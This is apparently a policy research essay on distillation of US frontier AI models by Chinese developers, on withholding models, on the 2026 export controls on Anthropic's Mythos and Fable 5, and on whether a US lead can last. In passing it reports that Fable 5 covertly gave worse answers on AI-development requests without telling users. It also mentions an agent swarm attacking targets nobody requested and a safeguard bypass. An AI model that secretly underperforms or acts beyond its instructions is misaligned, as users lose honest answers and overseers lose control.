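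Buyers evade chip controls too. Mint reported that $1 billion of banned chips had entered China within a few months in 2025. The November rule also relies on checking customers' identities, and API providers face the same problem with false accounts. But a customer that wants more than 750 H100s is large enough to investigate, whereas a distiller can divide its requests among thousands of accounts that each look ordinary.

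Many of the proposed penalties for distillation also work by restricting access to chips. Companies on the Entity List face a presumption that the bureau will refuse their licences. That is a serious threat to a company that hopes to buy H200s or keep renting them overseas, but a weaker one to a company that already trains on smuggled or Chinese chips. If the government tightened chip controls until Chinese developers had little legal access left, it would have less to take away from those that distill.

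Resellers may be more vulnerable to sanctions. IAPS thinks the 2022 law is broad enough to cover companies that give distillers significant technological support, which could include the services that sell access through false accounts. These services earn more from more traffic, so they have no reason to stop it themselves. But Anthropic says MiniMax set up a reseller through a shell company, and a distiller that can do that once can probably do it again after sanctions.

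## Keeping the strongest models internal

Instead of trying to block certain customers from a model it sells, a developer can keep the model off the market, since nobody can distill a model they can't query. Epoch AI pointed out in April 2026 that leading developers could reserve their most powerful models for themselves or a few customers, which would make it hard for followers to keep up by distilling.

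### Forms of withholding

Developers can withhold a model completely or in part:

| Form | Who can query the strongest model | What a follower can still collect |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before release | Only the developer's staff, until release | Nothing until release, then any answer |
| Selected customers | Staff and approved organisations | Little, unless someone misuses a customer's access |
| Own products only | Anyone who uses the developer's apps | Whatever the apps display |
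| Weaker public model | Only staff and perhaps a few partners | The weaker model's answers |

Restricting a model to the developer's own products protects it less than the other forms of restriction. Users of an app still see the answers and can write software to copy them. According to Interconnects, Anthropic did not confirm whether the distillers it reported in February had used its API, its chat app or its programming tool, Claude Code.

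A developer that keeps its strongest model internal can still earn money from a weaker public one. If it trains the public model on the internal model's answers, a follower that distills the public model also gets some of the internal model's skills. If the public model is as good as the internal one was three months ago, followers are in roughly the same position as if the developer had delayed releasing the internal model by three months.

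### What a delay gains

A follower can't start copying a model until the leader releases it, so each month of delay adds a month to the follower's lag behind the leader's internal frontier. The follower's lag behind the public frontier doesn't change, because the public also has to wait. The extra time benefits only people who can use the model before its release.

Holding models back also extends a developer's lead only once. A leader that delays every release by two months stays two months further ahead of followers, but doesn't gain another two months with each model.

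Delaying a model's release also helps only up to a point. If the leader's effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute and no distillation would be 10.2 months behind. If the copying cycle takes five months, delaying release beyond 5.2 months doesn't add to the lag, because the follower can reach the same level by itself just as soon. The real limit is probably lower, since the follower can still learn from other public models.

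### The restricted releases of 2026

Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage the company's own systems. Outsiders first heard about the model at the end of March, when a misconfigured content system at Anthropic leaked details, according to mtslive's *The Day After Mythos*. On 7 April the company announced that it would not release the model generally. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) attributes the decision largely to the model's hacking skills, which included finding and exploiting unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Anthropic's safety policy did not require it to withhold the model.

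Instead, Anthropic offered the model to organisations that maintain important software, on condition that they used it only for cybersecurity. When it later expanded this programme, Project Glasswing, Anthropic estimated that for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. The blogger Simon Willison quotes the company's longer-term plan to offer models of this class widely once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs.

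On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers without some safeguards, and Claude Fable 5 went on general sale. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that both versions used the same underlying model, but that Fable 5 redirected certain requests about hacking, biology, chemistry and distillation to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's staff had therefore been using a model of this class for 15 weeks before ordinary customers could. With a five-month copying cycle, this delay raises a follower's minimum lag behind Anthropic's staff to about eight and a half months.

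OpenAI similarly released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners on 26 June, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported. OpenAI said the government had requested the limited release and called it a short-term step. In September OpenAI restricted access to the cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon with limited initial access.

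### Whether distillation was a reason

Distillation was not among the main reasons Anthropic gave for withholding Mythos Preview. A company might prefer to give a security reason rather than a commercial one, but Anthropic's later conduct supports its explanation. Nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, it began selling Fable 5 to anyone through an API, which would have been a strange choice if distillation had been its main worry.

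Distillation was one reason Anthropic restricted some requests to Fable 5. Anthropic also limited the model's help with building advanced AI models by having it give worse answers without telling the user. The system card, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, says the aim was to avoid speeding up "the actors most willing to violate these terms". Developers and researchers objected strongly, and Anthropic soon changed the policy, according to *Behold Mythos!* in the newsletter The Batch. Fable 5 now refuses these requests or passes them to a weaker model, and tells the user either way.

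The most direct proposal to withhold models because of distillation came from outside the companies, in Elbaum's (2026) *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*. It suggests that the US military place staff inside AI companies to spot important new capabilities early. The National Security Council could then delay a model's public release while the military built it into its systems, and the government would compensate the company for lost sales. Elbaum acknowledges that rivals could start distilling within days of the release, but notes that companies release new models every four to six months, so the military would be using the next model by the time a rival had copied the previous one.

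The copying cycle partly supports this argument. A two-month exclusive window gives the military two extra months, provided it can put the model to use that quickly. Elbaum himself warns that the military's testing can't keep up with the pace of AI updates, so some of the window might pass before it could use the model.

### Export controls on a running model

In April, Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) proposed that the United States and its partners control access to running models as well as to chips. The US government did this in June, though for a different purpose.

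On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for certain exports and takes effect immediately, without public consultation. According to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic needed a licence to send Mythos 5 or Fable 5 abroad or to give any foreign person access, including its own foreign staff in the United States.

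Anthropic had no quick way to tell which users were foreign, so it shut off both models for everyone but kept its other models available. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern, but that it understood the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The former White House AI adviser David Sacks said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a serious bypass, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique it had seen exposed only a few minor, known software flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find.

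Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains the two legal grounds in the letter, neither of which concerns distillation. One is a 2018 law that lets the department put interim controls on emerging technologies. The other is a regulation on exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

Applying these powers to a model behind an API was new. The department's export bureau had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that giving a foreigner remote access to software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. The Biden administration's 2025 rule covered model weights, which API customers never receive. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, distinguishes controls on the weights, on dangerous outputs and on any use of the running model. Controlling the weights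 fits the law best but would affect only a company's foreign staff. The legal case for controlling dangerous outputs is arguable, because the regulations count some information as technology. To justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters were inadequate, which was in dispute.

On 26 June the department relaxed the order to let approved organisations, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 without a licence, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Four days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. DW reported that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively and cooperate with the government.

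The suspension also limited how much Moonshot could have distilled from Fable 5 to develop Kimi K3, as the White House claims it did. Fable 5 had been on sale for only about 18 days, three in June and 15 in July, when Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July. Moonshot could have added some Fable 5 data late in training, especially as it planned to publish the weights later, by 27 July. But Fable 5 can't have been the source of most of Kimi K3's abilities.

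### What critics said

Many critics objected less to government control than to how the department used it. Four House members from both parties asked what evidence and criteria the department had relied on, and whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability. Their letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), also asked whether the department had followed the consultation process that the 2018 law requires. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and had not needed to. S&P Global (2026) reported that he also said companies now knew the bureau had tools to limit the spread of models if companies did not use the government's voluntary review process before release. Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe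 releases, but wants a law with clear standards.

More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes experts who argued that the order had taken the best models away from defenders without any real risk to justify it. Chris McGuire said in *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026) that Canadians had lost access to the models while loopholes still let the chips that make such models reach China.

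### The costs

A company that withholds a model loses sales that would help pay for its next generation of chips. If the lost revenue left a leader with a fifth less compute, it would lose about a month of progress at 15-fold annual growth, which would cancel the gain from delaying its releases by a month. Elbaum adds that a company that waits while its rivals sell could lose market share and staff. A short delay before a release costs much less than never selling the model.

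Outsiders also find problems that a company misses. Before Anthropic launched Fable 5, the company, government testers and private groups spent thousands of hours trying to break its safeguards, yet an outsider found a new way around them within days. The technique may have been minor, as Anthropic says, but a model that only staff use wouldn't get this kind of scrutiny. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to outside testers, including government bodies, and published a long report on it, but with an internal model the company decides who tests it and what they see.

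Without a public release, other people also know less about what AI can do. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for about a month before outsiders heard of it, and it would have been six weeks if the news hadn't leaked. During that time, governments and companies that run important systems could not prepare for the model's hacking abilities because they didn't know about them.

Power could become more concentrated too. Leaders can use their best models to speed up their own research, according to Epoch AI. It considers the effect small so far but expects it to grow within a few years, which would widen the gap between a company that keeps its best model and everyone else. Anthropic limited customers' use of Fable 5 for AI development work, so its own researchers already had help that customers couldn't buy. Lambert criticised these limits because he considers it important for safety that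 people outside the few leading developers can work on and understand AI.

Governments also gain power if they approve the customers. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites reports that other leading developers have accepted government approval of customers for their most advanced systems. Allied countries then depend on decisions made in Washington. After the June order, French President Emmanuel Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this dependence with Europe's reliance on GPS. The United States could deny other countries the signal, so Europe built its own satellite system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that the order was probably a response to a security problem and not aimed at Europe, which may be right, but European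 users still lost access.

Customers who lose access may also turn to the followers. CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that the ban pushed European and Asian customers to look for more reliable suppliers, and that open-weight models are attractive because no country can suddenly ban their use. If so, withholding American models could help Chinese developers earn the money they need for chips.

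### How long a withheld model stays ahead

Withholding one model achieves little if another developer sells an equally good one. A follower that wants programming answers can switch from Claude to GPT, so how much it can learn depends on the strongest model anyone sells. The leading developers would all have to withhold their strongest models, and each has a reason to sell while the others wait.

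Followers can also catch up in a skill without distilling it directly. If the American developer that compared Zhipu's newest model with Mythos Preview was right, Zhipu had caught up at building exploits by September, only about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and three months after Fable 5 went on sale with filters on cyber requests. Zhipu may have done this by improving its model's general programming skills, which Fable 5's filters did not block. This is only one skill, but it suggests that keeping a model from the public delays rivals by less than the copying cycle implies.

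AEI, a Washington think tank, wrote that a Chinese model released in June might match Mythos on cybersecurity. If it meant Zhipu's GLM-5.2, the claim was premature, since CAISI's tests put that model only level with Claude Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks.

Withholding a model also doesn't stop know-how or weights from leaking. Even restricted access can fail, as it did when an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos Preview.

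### Whether leaders will give up their APIs

Lambert wrote in February that if distillation were an extreme risk, companies would restrict their models to their own products. He thought some might do this, partly because cheap Chinese models were undercutting API prices, but he thought no leading developer would risk giving up its API anytime soon.

Lambert's prediction has held so far. Within two months Anthropic had withheld its strongest model, an apparent counterexample, but by June it was selling a newer model of the same class through its API at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. When evidence of distillation grew in the autumn, Anthropic and OpenAI strengthened their defences and kept selling access.

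APIs have nonetheless become more restricted than the ones he described. A customer who asks Fable 5 for help with hacking may get an answer from an older model, and Anthropic now keeps business customers' data for 30 days to detect misuse. The June order also showed that a company can be forced to stop selling a model. The suspension lasted less than three weeks, and followers could query Opus 4.8 throughout.

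## Strategies that depend on a lasting lead

As long as the leaders sell access to strong models, any plan that relies on staying ahead has to account for copying. How much copying it would take to undermine a plan depends on what the lead is for and how long it has to last.

### What people want a lead for

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, describes two futures. In the one Anthropic wants, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028 and the lead is growing, so China doesn't match that year's best models until 2029 or 2030. Democracies use the time to set rules for AI, harden their networks and sell their systems abroad. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China makes up the difference by putting AI to work faster at home and selling cheaper systems abroad. Anthropic thinks the outcome depends on whether the US closes the gaps in its chip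 controls, curbs distillation and promotes exports of American AI, all of which would profit the company.

Anthropic's chief executive has since proposed slowing down, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), because AI has been speeding up its own development since about the summer and because in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He thinks "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the danger if developers spent it on making models behave as intended. He proposes putting outside evaluators inside every frontier company, then coordinating among companies in democracies, and finally coordinating with authoritarian governments. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) adds a call for legal speed limits on AI that builds its own successors. Amodei still rejects a full pause, partly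 because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

Amodei's year or two is a delay in reaching dangerous capabilities, not a lead over China. American companies need a lead only if they slow down alone. If every frontier developer slowed down together, they could have the delay without a lead.

Military plans treat the lead as a source of superiority in war. Situational Awareness' *IIId. The Free World Must Prevail* argues that a lead of "a year or two or three" on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could be as decisive as the American advantage in the 1991 Gulf War, in which the coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. Elbaum's more modest plan would give the US military new models before the public gets them. A recent executive order already provides for voluntary early access of up to 30 days. Elbaum would lengthen that window and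 use it to train the models on fresh data from the theatre of operations, which rivals can't get by querying the public version. The plan doesn't require a lead of any fixed length, as long as the military fields a capability before a rival can copy it and field its own.

Some writers put more weight on the US advantage in chips than on a short research lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* recommends preserving the compute advantage for as long as possible, guarding technical secrets, and competing hard on applications. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American compute advantage at nine to one and considers it more valuable than a research lead of a few months.

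### A year or two against a few months

Most measurements put Chinese models four to seven months behind, so Anthropic's target is roughly two to six times the present lag. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, gave a slightly longer estimate in July, saying that the American lead averaged six to nine months and could have been 12 to 18 without distillation, according to *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026). ChinaTalk cites a similar estimate from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that a 16-fold compute advantage would produce a lead of about 13 months, of which distillation would close 6.5 months.

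Both estimates imply that distillation cancels about half the US lead. If the US could lead by at most 13 months without leakage, it can lose only one month to leakage and still keep a 12-month lead. If it could lead by 18, it can lose six. Under either estimate, the US could not get a 24-month lead even if nobody copied anything. Neither estimate is very firm, because Chhabra works for a company that wants stricter controls and the Institute for Progress had to rely on scarce evidence, such as DeepSeek's small distilled models.

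Rearranged, the lag formula shows that a lead of t years needs a compute gap of d × g^t, where g is the leader's yearly growth in effective compute and d is distillation's saving factor:

| Growth g | 12 months, no distillation | 12 months, d = 3 | 24 months, no distillation | 24 months, d = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 25 | 75 |
| 15 | 15 | 45 | 225 | 675 |
| 30 | 30 | 90 | 900 | 2,700 |

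Anthropic cites a study that expects stricter controls to leave the US with about 11 times China's compute. At 15-fold growth, that gives a lead of 10.6 months without distillation and 5.8 months with it. Anthropic also cites an analysis that expects Huawei's output of computing power to fall from 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 2% in 2027. The 50-fold gap in 2027 would be enough for a 12-month lead even with distillation. But that comparison covers only new chips from one Chinese company and leaves out chips that Chinese developers already own, smuggle or rent.

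On these figures, a 12-month lead is possible if the US restricts both chips and distillation much more effectively than it has so far. A 24-month lead would require either much slower progress or a lead that starts to grow by itself.

### Which lead counts

Published estimates of the lag mostly compare public models, but Amodei's plan depends on the lead in internal models, because safety researchers need time with a dangerous model before a rival has one as capable. ChinaTalk adds two months to the usual seven, for an internal lead of about nine months, reasoning that American companies often hold their best models for months while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

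Military plans depend on what each side has in service. Anthropic argues that a government can field a new targeting or hacking capability within weeks of a model acquiring it. Elbaum's warning about slow military testing suggests it can take much longer. If the US took six months to field a model and China took one, a seven-month US lead in models would shrink to two months in the field. If the US took nine months, China would field its model a month before the US did.

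A country's ability to set rules for others depends on whose AI systems they use. Anthropic concedes that China could win adoption abroad with slightly weaker models that are cheaper and run in the customer's own data centre.

Parrack describes a lead that distillation can't remove. Even if both countries had equally good models, the US could run about nine times as many copies. Count China's total compute as one unit and America's as nine. If China put half its compute into research and one American company matched that amount, the US would have 8.5 units left for everything else, 17 times China's remaining half unit. If four American companies each matched China's research, the ratio would be 14. This lead matters for work that improves with more copies, such as checking millions of lines of code for flaws, but less where one good model is enough, as it might be for a group that wants help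 with a pathogen.

### Spending the lead

A leader that slows down alone uses up its lead. Suppose American companies are seven months ahead and slow to half their normal speed while a rival keeps its pace. They lose half a month of lead each month, so the rival catches up after 14 months, when they are seven months behind where they would have been at full speed. Slowing by a different amount changes how long this takes, but they can still delay their progress by at most seven months before the rival catches up.

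ChinaTalk argues that a slowdown would use up less of the lead than this because the rival would slow down too. It compares Chinese companies to a cyclist riding in another's slipstream. They learn from new American models, so they would have less to learn if fewer came out. If American progress stopped completely, they could copy the last American model within about seven months, but they would need their own research to go further. ChinaTalk estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind without any help. If so, they would need that long to pass the last American model, and a slowdown could provide about 13 months, the low end of what Amodei wants.

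In this simple model, stopping distillation increases the time followers take to match a paused leader from seven months to 13 or 14, but doesn't delay when they overtake it. The model assumes that followers' own research continues at its old speed. If a copied model sped up that research, they would overtake the leader sooner.

A cap on compute would set the leader back less than a cap on progress. If the leader's effective compute grows 15-fold a year and it permanently gives up half its research compute, it falls back by 3.1 months once and then continues at its old rate. Parrack adds that haste also causes setbacks. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and the company has notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. A steadier pace might avoid some of these problems, but one company's bad year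 is little evidence that slowing down would make up for the lost time.

### Whether a small lead can grow

The case for a lead of a year or more depends on compounding. A leader can use its best model to write code and run experiments, which gets it to the next model sooner, and that model speeds up research further. Epoch AI thinks this could widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stayed the same, because companies with more chips can run more copies of the best models.

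If a leader and a follower speed up in the same way, the lag between them stays the same in months, but the difference in what their models can do grows. Suppose each generation of models doubles research speed, so that the leader finishes its generations in months 0, 12, 18 and 21. A follower that starts seven months behind finishes in months 7, 19, 25 and 28, always seven months later. But in month 24 the leader has its fourth generation and the follower is still on its second.

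The lag also grows only if the follower takes longer over each step. Parrack estimates that a leading American company with 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart might do research 1.9 times as fast if both had equally good models. The next table uses that ratio for the follower's own research and gives the month in which each generation is ready. Copying a generation takes the follower seven months.

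| Generation | Leader | Follower copies every generation | Follower copies only generation 2 | Follower never copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 12 | 19 | 19 | 30 |
| 3 | 18 | 25 | 30 | 41 |
| 4 | 21 | 28 | 36 | 47 |

The lag stays at seven months with copying but grows to 26 without it, which is how a short lead could become the longer one Anthropic wants.

The middle column corresponds to a CNAS warning that each American model generation Chinese developers distill locks in gains just as AI is about to speed up research. MiniMax already claims that its M2.7 model helped with its own training. In *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, Wildeford and Bearman similarly argue that a country that closes the gap by distillation enters the loop of AI speeding up AI research "from a stronger starting position". In the example, a follower that copies the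 second generation and then loses access reaches the fourth 11 months earlier than one that never copied. It is still 15 months behind the leader, because a better starting point doesn't give it more chips.

So distillation can limit a compounding lead only while the leader keeps selling its newest models. A leader that kept generations 3 and 4 to itself would extend its lead but give up the revenue from selling them. Wildeford and Bearman acknowledge that the size of the gain from distillation is disputed.

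### What the evidence on AI-driven research can settle

In April, Epoch AI considered the gains from using AI in AI research small. By September, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. Both may have been right at the time. Amodei has seen Anthropic's internal work and outsiders haven't, but in his essay's opening argument he gives no measurement separating AI's contribution from that of extra chips and staff.

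Measured lags show that compounding had not left followers behind by mid-2026. UK AISI found that the lag in cyber capabilities had narrowed over the previous year. These measurements are weak evidence about later in the year, because a speed-up that began in the summer would barely show up in models released by mid-2026. They also don't cover models that the leaders use only internally, where compounding would appear first.

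The most important unknown is how much faster research gets with more compute. Parrack's estimate implies that research speed rises with roughly the square root of compute (3.5^0.51 = 1.9). If the exponent were 0.3, the American company would be only 1.5 times as fast, and the follower that never copies would be 17 months behind at the fourth generation. If it were 0.8, the follower would be 43 months behind. The true exponent depends on how much research companies can do in parallel and how much has to wait for earlier results. Companies could learn a lot about it by giving similar teams different amounts of compute, but they have little reason to publish the results.

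### Whether a lead feeds the race

Critics object that a plan to stay ahead gives the other side a reason to speed up. thezvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, supports export controls but doubts that a strongly adversarial framing leads to good outcomes. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the US can't stop while China continues, but asks what Amodei wants to lead in, by how much and for how long. Bauschard also asks how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage, and why anyone should assume that the US would still control AI that powerful.

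The New Indian Express's *Who gets to set AI's speed?* makes the objection more precise with a preprint from KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit. The preprint models a race between two players whose outcome depends on the gap between them, the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control and doubt about whether the prize exists. Both players may pause, both may race, both may want to pause but fear that the other won't, or the leader may pause while the laggard sprints. Amodei's plan assumes the last outcome and tries to prevent it with chip controls. In the model, the sprint ends when the laggard becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, and cutting its chip supply doesn't have that effect.

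The winner's advantage matters too. Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that Donald Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". If both governments believe that, the model leaves hardly any room for an agreement. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook".

The model leaves out copying, however. A laggard that gets much of its progress from the leader can't advance at full speed while the leader pauses, so pausing may be safer than the model suggests. But Wildeford and Bearman warn that distillation makes Chinese capabilities look more independent than they are. They compare this to the "missile gap" of the Cold War, when American policymakers wrongly believed the Soviet Union was ahead and planned badly. A government that takes a copied AI model as proof that its rival is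 an equal could speed up its own development needlessly.

Anthropic responds to the objection that leads cause races by arguing that a close race is more dangerous, because companies under pressure release models before testing them properly and governments hesitate to regulate. This is a plausible argument for a comfortable lead, but trying to get one may itself create that pressure. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial racing is dangerous but doubts that the industry should police itself, and points out that Amodei's company is currently winning and preparing to sell shares.

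### Whether the controls can hold

Amodei's conditions for slowing down include chip controls, better protection against theft and measures against distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Weakness in any one of these can undermine a plan that depends on a lead. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if a rival can close most of it overnight by distilling models or stealing weights and methods. He sees this as a reason to slow down, since securing a company against a state takes time.

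Anthropic expects distillers to find ways around its new safeguards. Hidden reasoning may also be less of an obstacle than it seems. ChinaTalk describes research in which a model learned to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and student models trained on the reconstructions improved greatly. An agent's actions are harder to hide because many of its tools run on the customer's computer. Since a follower can check code by running it, the visible actions may be enough to distill programming, the skill that matters most for AI research.

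Imperfect controls can still be useful. In the generation table, a follower that loses access after one copy ends up eight months further behind than one that copies everything. A control that works only some of the time will have part of that effect. The objection is much stronger against a plan built on a 12-month lead with room for one month of leakage than against a plan that benefits from any delay.

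### Coordinating with rivals

If American and Chinese developers slowed down together, neither would need a lead, and distillation would matter much less. Amodei's essay describes four increasingly ambitious agreements with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause, according to The New Indian Express. The less ambitious agreements are easier to reach because an engineered pandemic would hurt both sides, whoever started it.

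Verification is the main difficulty. The New Indian Express points out that the 1963 test ban treaty covered only nuclear tests that other countries could detect, which excluded underground ones. Later arms agreements capped missiles, which satellites could count. A data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions. Evaluators inside the companies could tell the difference, and Anthropic has begun working with some, but China would have to admit them too. Limits on chips would be easier to check than limits on research, although Amodei concedes that companies might game limits on inputs.

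Talks so far have produced little. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* reports that American officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. The Chinese side defended it as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments. In September the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

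Anthropic argues that the US can bargain best when it is far ahead. China might accept safety rules in exchange for things that only the leader can offer, such as chips or access to its models. But a leader with a large advantage has less reason to make concessions, and a rival that expects to fall further behind may prefer to race while it still can. The Chengdu talks and the hotline both date from when the lead was well under a year, so they can't show whether a longer lead would achieve more.

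Plans that depend on a lead and efforts to coordinate with China also interfere with each other. Beijing objects most to chip controls and penalties for distillation, and Amodei wants to keep the export controls while he seeks an agreement. China may refuse to discuss limits on the pace of AI development with a country that is trying to hold it back. But if the US gave up the controls first and the talks failed, it would have less lead time and little left to trade.

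### What a few months can buy

Cyber defence is the clearest case in which a short lead has been useful. After Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected partners in April, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025, almost 20 times their monthly average for that year. They did this before rivals had a comparable model, and the fixes stay useful after the lead ends.

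Alignment research may benefit in the same way if its results last. A deception-detection method that works on the next generation of models is useful even if a rival catches up a few months later. If the method works only on the current generation, a lead of a few months helps much less, and a fast research loop shortens each generation.

A single period of exclusive access gives the military no lasting advantage, so Elbaum's plan has to succeed with every new model. With a seven-month lag, the military would have to test and install each one in less than seven months.
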